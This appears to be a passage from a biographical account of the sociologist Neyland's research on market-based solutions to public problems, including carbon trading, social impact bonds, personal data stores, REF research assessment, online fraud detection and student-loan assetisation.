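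## Comparing markets, research assessment and fraud detection

Neyland was still working on the airport system when he began Market-Based Initiatives as Solutions to Techno-Scientific Problems (MISTS) on 1 March 2013. The project examined policies that try to solve a public problem by creating or imitating a market. The European Research Council, which funds research for the European Union, supported it with a Starting Grant (313173), an award for researchers building up their own teams.

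At the airport he had watched one group of people at work for three years. MISTS compared policies in several fields, so he and his colleagues relied more on interviews and documents.

### The MISTS project

CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists four planned studies: an attempt to build a market for privacy, an incentive for vaccine research, a scheme for trading evidence about electronic waste, and a national system for making STS research competitive. The team wanted to know why people turn to markets for such problems, how these arrangements develop, and how a problem and its solution change each other.

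AMRO lists an earlier article by Neyland, from 2012, that treats electronic waste as a case of market failure. But waste is not among the six main cases in the project's book, which are carbon trading, social impact bonds, student loans, privacy, vaccines and research.

Two records titled *Market-Based Initiatives as Solutions to Techno-Scientific Problems* give different end dates for the grant. Up2Europe's record gives 28 February 2018, exactly five years after the start, while the record from GSI (2014), a German research centre, gives 30 September 2018. The later date is probably right, because GSI last changed its record in 2023 and the earlier date looks like the original plan before an extension.

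When the project's website opened in March 2014, *Can markets solve problems?* (2014) in the *Journal of Cultural Economy* named Neyland and Sveta Milyaeva as the people working on the project at Goldsmiths. Vera Ehrenstein wrote the book with them.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the method as "long-term, comparative ethnography". In *A Guide for Market-Based Interventions and Public Problems*, her 2022 review of the book, Daria Lebedeva, then a master's student at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, writes that the main evidence came from five years of work on policy, legal and historical documents and more than 150 interviews with politicians, managers, experts and other interested parties.

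Interviews let the team study negotiations that had already finished and cover far more than three people could have observed. But they are weaker evidence of what happened than direct observation. At the airport, Neyland learned from a live test that the demonstrations he had been giving were misleading. If he had relied on interviews with the engineers a week earlier, they would probably have told him that the system worked.

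### The argument of the book

Many scholars explain policies of this kind as neoliberalism, a political programme of extending markets and competition into areas that the state used to run. In *Can Markets Solve Problems?* (2019), Neyland, Ehrenstein and Milyaeva find this explanation too general. They argue that there is no single thing called "the market", so they examine the particular devices (such as pricing formulas or contract clauses), relationships and practices behind each policy.

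They organise each chapter around a "market sensibility", meaning an economic idea and the practices that go with it. Neyland had used "sensibility" in *Organizational Ethnography* for much the same reason, to avoid suggesting a fixed set of rules.

| Public problem | Intervention | Market sensibility |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | European Union Emissions Trading System | Trade and exchange |
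| Funding of university research | Research Excellence Framework | Competition |
| Privacy | Personal data stores and data protection law | Property and ownership |
| Children at risk of going into care | Social impact bond in Essex | Investment and return |
| Access to pneumococcal vaccines in poorer countries | Advance market commitment | Incentive |
| Cost of higher education | Student loans and their sale | Selling |

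Carbon trading shows why the authors distrust talk of "the market". The European Union limits total emissions, and companies need an allowance for each unit of carbon they emit. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply should have allowances left over to sell to one that can't. But officials had to predict production when they distributed the allowances. When companies produced less than expected, they had allowances to spare and little reason to cut emissions. Companies could also move production to countries with weaker climate laws.

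Each repair to the system meant more bargaining among politicians, officials, industry lobbyists and environmental campaigners. Neyland and colleagues call this "negotiated technocracy" because the calculations are technical, but people have to keep negotiating over what goes into them.

The vaccine scheme required years of similar work before anyone could buy a dose. Drug companies did not want to invest in vaccines that poorer countries might be unable to afford, so donors committed money in advance. International organisations, donors and companies then had to agree on the price, the likely demand and which vaccine to choose. The authors call these talks "financial diplomacy".

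The Essex case is the most troubling. In a social impact bond, private investors pay for a public service, and the government repays them with a return that depends on the results. Essex County Council used one to fund therapy for children at risk of going into care. The investors wanted to limit their risk, so the contract tied their return to the number of days in care that the scheme prevented. This gave them a reason to keep children out of care even when a child might have needed it. The council also had to start paying returns before it received the savings meant to fund them.

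According to Lebedeva, the authors conclude that the contract almost guaranteed the investors a profit, while its benefit to the council was open to dispute. She adds that the children nearly disappeared from the investors' discussions, which were about financial measures.

The book does not give a yes or no answer to the question in its title. It argues that people redefine a public problem while trying to solve it, so nobody can judge the solution against a fixed problem. In Essex, a problem about children's lives became one about days in care. The book calls for everyone affected to have a say in how officials define the problem, and for officials to revise the definition as the work goes on. It also recommends judging success with qualitative methods alongside the usual calculations.

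This explains well how a policy can meet its targets and still disappoint people, but it is less useful to a council choosing between a bond and paying for the therapy itself. The council would need to know how similar children fared under each arrangement, and it cannot learn that from interviews about the negotiations.

### The market for personal data

Milyaeva and Neyland first published on the personal data market in a 2016 article, *Market innovation as framing, productive friction and bricolage*. In the sociology of markets, "framing" means settling what is for sale and what the buyer and seller can ignore. Friction is productive when a disagreement leads to something new, and bricolage is making something from whatever is available. In this market, the available materials included old ideas about property, newer ones about consumer rights, and a great deal of data that companies had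 already collected.

In the book, as Lebedeva describes it, lawyers had long defended privacy as protection against intrusion into a person's private space. This works fairly well for a house, but data can be in many places at once, and companies can make money from it without going near the person it describes.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, identified the collection of data for profit as a public problem and treated privacy as a consumer's right. Some economists objected that privacy held back growth. But if people were consumers of privacy, companies could sell it to them, and they began to offer tools that showed users who was tracking them or calculated what their data was worth.

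Another product was the personal data store, where people put their data and decided who could use it, for what purpose and at what price. For example, someone planning a holiday might let a travel company see her past trips for a month in return for a small payment. The store would pass the data to the company and the money to her, and she would keep control of her other data.

This changes the meaning of privacy. Under the older idea, the travel company would be intruding if it looked at her trips without good reason. With a data store, she is responsible for deciding whether to let the company look. The store can also do little about data that an airline or a website has already collected, so she could manage her account carefully and still have little privacy.

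The European Union chose to legislate instead, through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies protested that it would restrict growth, and legislators replied that privacy was a fundamental right. But legislators also had to show that the law would allow data to move freely. They presented it as a way to remove national barriers and create a single European market, and included a right to "data portability", which lets people take their data from one company to another.

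Both the law and the data store therefore give people control over the movement of data rather than simply keeping others out. Consultor's sales plan for the airport system had already treated data protection as something to sell.

Both approaches also need people who know their rights and have time to use them. Lebedeva thinks the book should have examined this more closely. A policy that makes people responsible for protecting their own data may encourage them to act like the self-reliant consumers that critics of neoliberalism describe. She finds the same gap in the chapter on student loans.

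Carol Bacchi had made a similar complaint about *Mundane Governance*, which she thought neglected how power produces certain kinds of people. Two reviewers found this gap in different books, which suggests a limit to Neyland's approach. He explains very well how officials and engineers put an arrangement together, but says less about how living under it affects people.

Lebedeva's other objections are milder. She finds the amount of theory uneven from chapter to chapter, and thinks some of the cases assume readers already know the economics. She also points out that several sensibilities appear in every case, so a different choice might have led to different findings. The authors partly accept this in their conclusion, where they say no single sensibility is enough to explain any of the cases. On the whole she admires the book, especially for keeping the political conflict in view.

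### How academics agree on quality

In his inaugural lecture at Goldsmiths, Neyland took his colleagues through a market-like system they knew from experience. The lecture was subtitled "An expedition through the REF and other 'neoliberal' times". In the abstract of *This Is The Modern World?*, Neyland, Ehrenstein and Milyaeva remark that the term "neoliberalism" "loses as much as it gains in usage".

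The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the British system for assessing university research. Panels of academics grade the work that universities submit, and the government uses the results to distribute funding. Universities therefore compete for money, and the system is also supposed to make British research more competitive internationally.

The book's chapter on the REF examines why the people involved regard the competition as fair when its results are so unequal. One reason is that the panels represent different disciplines, regions and backgrounds. Another is that the scores are anonymous. They cover whole departments, so individual academics cannot appeal against the marks for their own work, whereas a driver caught by a speed camera could ask to see the photograph.

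Milyaeva and Neyland returned to the subject in *Let's agree to agree* (2023), an article in *Social Studies of Science* based on interviews with panel members. Academics from different traditions have different ideas of good research. A sociologist who works with statistics may find an ethnography of one office too narrow, while an ethnographer may find the statistics superficial. They could argue about this for months, but REF panels have to grade the work by a deadline.

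Milyaeva and Neyland found that the procedure itself makes agreement possible. Panel members compare work with benchmarks, score it, calibrate their marks and bring them into line with one another. In calibration, several people mark the same piece of work and compare results, which can show a marker that he is harsher than the others. As they do this, panel members shift from judging work by the standards of their own tradition to placing it on a common scale.

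The article concludes that the "academic quality" measured by the REF is different from scientific quality. A grade shows that experts agreed within this procedure, but it doesn't establish whether a study's findings are true or its method sound. A panel could follow the procedure perfectly and still miss a statistical error.

The panel members' accounts are good evidence of how they understood the work. They are less reliable on whether the marks were fair, because people who have spent months on a procedure have some reason to defend it. The REF also assesses academics like Neyland and Milyaeva, so they were not outsiders.

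Like the airport's luggage rule, the REF works only after much preparation. Panel members need benchmarks and calibration before they can see a book as worth a particular grade. What counts as a result depends on preparation that is not visible in the result. This extends Neyland's argument about algorithms to a system in which people do the classifying.

### Fraud decisions in the moment

The airport system never handled real passengers in a working security service. By contrast, *Online fraud detection* (Yekta and Neyland, 2024), published after Neyland moved to Bristol, examines an organisation whose decisions affected customers immediately. It is a Customer Service Centre that decides whether online card payments are fraudulent. In these "card-not-present" payments, the buyer enters the card's details and nobody can inspect the card.

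Semire Yekta had already written about the subject in *The Social Construction of Online Fraud* (2019), a doctoral thesis at Goldsmiths that Neyland supervised. The thesis examines how online retailers use data to separate fraudulent customers from honest ones. Yekta argues that the data cannot be neutral, because people choose what to collect and how to analyse it.

Suppose somebody orders an expensive camera for delivery to an address that does not match the card's billing address. The buyer may be a thief, or a customer sending a present to her brother. The retailer may lose the camera if its staff approve the payment, or insult an honest customer and lose the sale if they refuse it. Taking a day to investigate would cost money and delay the order.

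Yekta and Neyland found that pressures of cost and time shorten a procedure that could otherwise be long. While making a decision, staff settle who is responsible for it and what counts as a good enough reason for it. Yekta and Neyland call this accountability "in the moment". This accountability stays inside the Centre, which helps to police fraud but falls outside the rules that govern the police.

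This complicates Neyland's argument from the airport project, where he relied on an ethics board to question the system. A board like that could review the Centre's general policy, but it could not help the woman with the camera before her order was refused.

The Centre's staff may explain their decisions to one another, so the decisions can be account-able in Garfinkel's sense even though customers cannot question them. The Centre cannot simply give outsiders its records, because they contain sensitive data and could teach criminals how to avoid detection. *Online fraud detection* leaves the move from internal to external accountability for further research. It studies one centre, so it does not establish how common the arrangement is or how often such centres turn away honest customers.

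### Valuation, assets and futures

By August 2023, Routledge had accepted Neyland's chapter *Algorithms and Valuation: in search of a means to get beyond opacity* for a handbook on valuation, the study of how people decide what things are worth. Neyland had also tackled opacity in *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm*. The chapter combines this concern with his work on markets, in which he had spent years studying how people value carbon, vaccines and research.

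His 2025 article in *Learning, Media and Technology*, "Assetisation as a means to solve public problems", takes its subject from the same line of research. Assetisation means turning something into an asset that somebody can own and that should bring in money later. MISTS had already studied this process in student loans. The British government sold loans in 1998 and again in 2017–18, presenting graduates' debts as something investors could buy.

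The later sale was harder to price because repayments on the newer loans depended on income, whereas early borrowers repaid fixed amounts, as on a mortgage. A buyer had to estimate what thousands of graduates would earn over many years. As with the airport's luggage alerts, a figure that looked precise depended on a chain of assumptions. If graduates' wages fell, the loans would be worth less, even though the amount owed had not changed.

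The University of Bristol also lists an article called "Futures work", in *Economy and Society*. Neyland and three Bristol colleagues took up the same phrase in a panel they organised at an STS conference in July 2024. In the panel description, Neyland, Coleman and colleagues (2024) say that STS researchers have always studied emerging technologies, but now also work in "future labs" and "digital futures institutes", where people expect them to help shape what comes next. They ask what happens to STS when others conscript it for this work.

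The question applies to Neyland because he helps run one of those institutes. He had also faced it at the airport, when the coordinator wanted him to assess the ethics of a system that did not yet exist, but there he could at least watch the engineers build it. A researcher asked about technology 20 years from now can't observe anything comparable and may have to rely on the promises of the people developing it.

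### Work on present-day AI

The panel description invites papers on "digital futures and emerging technology" but does not mention AI. However, the organisers accepted a paper on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. It argues that economic incentives shape safety more than legislative oversight does. This argument is close to the subject of MISTS, but accepting the paper for discussion does not mean Neyland agrees with it.

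His most direct involvement with current AI is the "AI Development Best Practice Tool", the project he led with the Sprite+ award. Bristol's Business School managed it until it ended in August 2026. The University of Bristol lists no publication or finished tool from the award, and it is unclear from the project's title whether the tool is software, a checklist or a set of guidelines.
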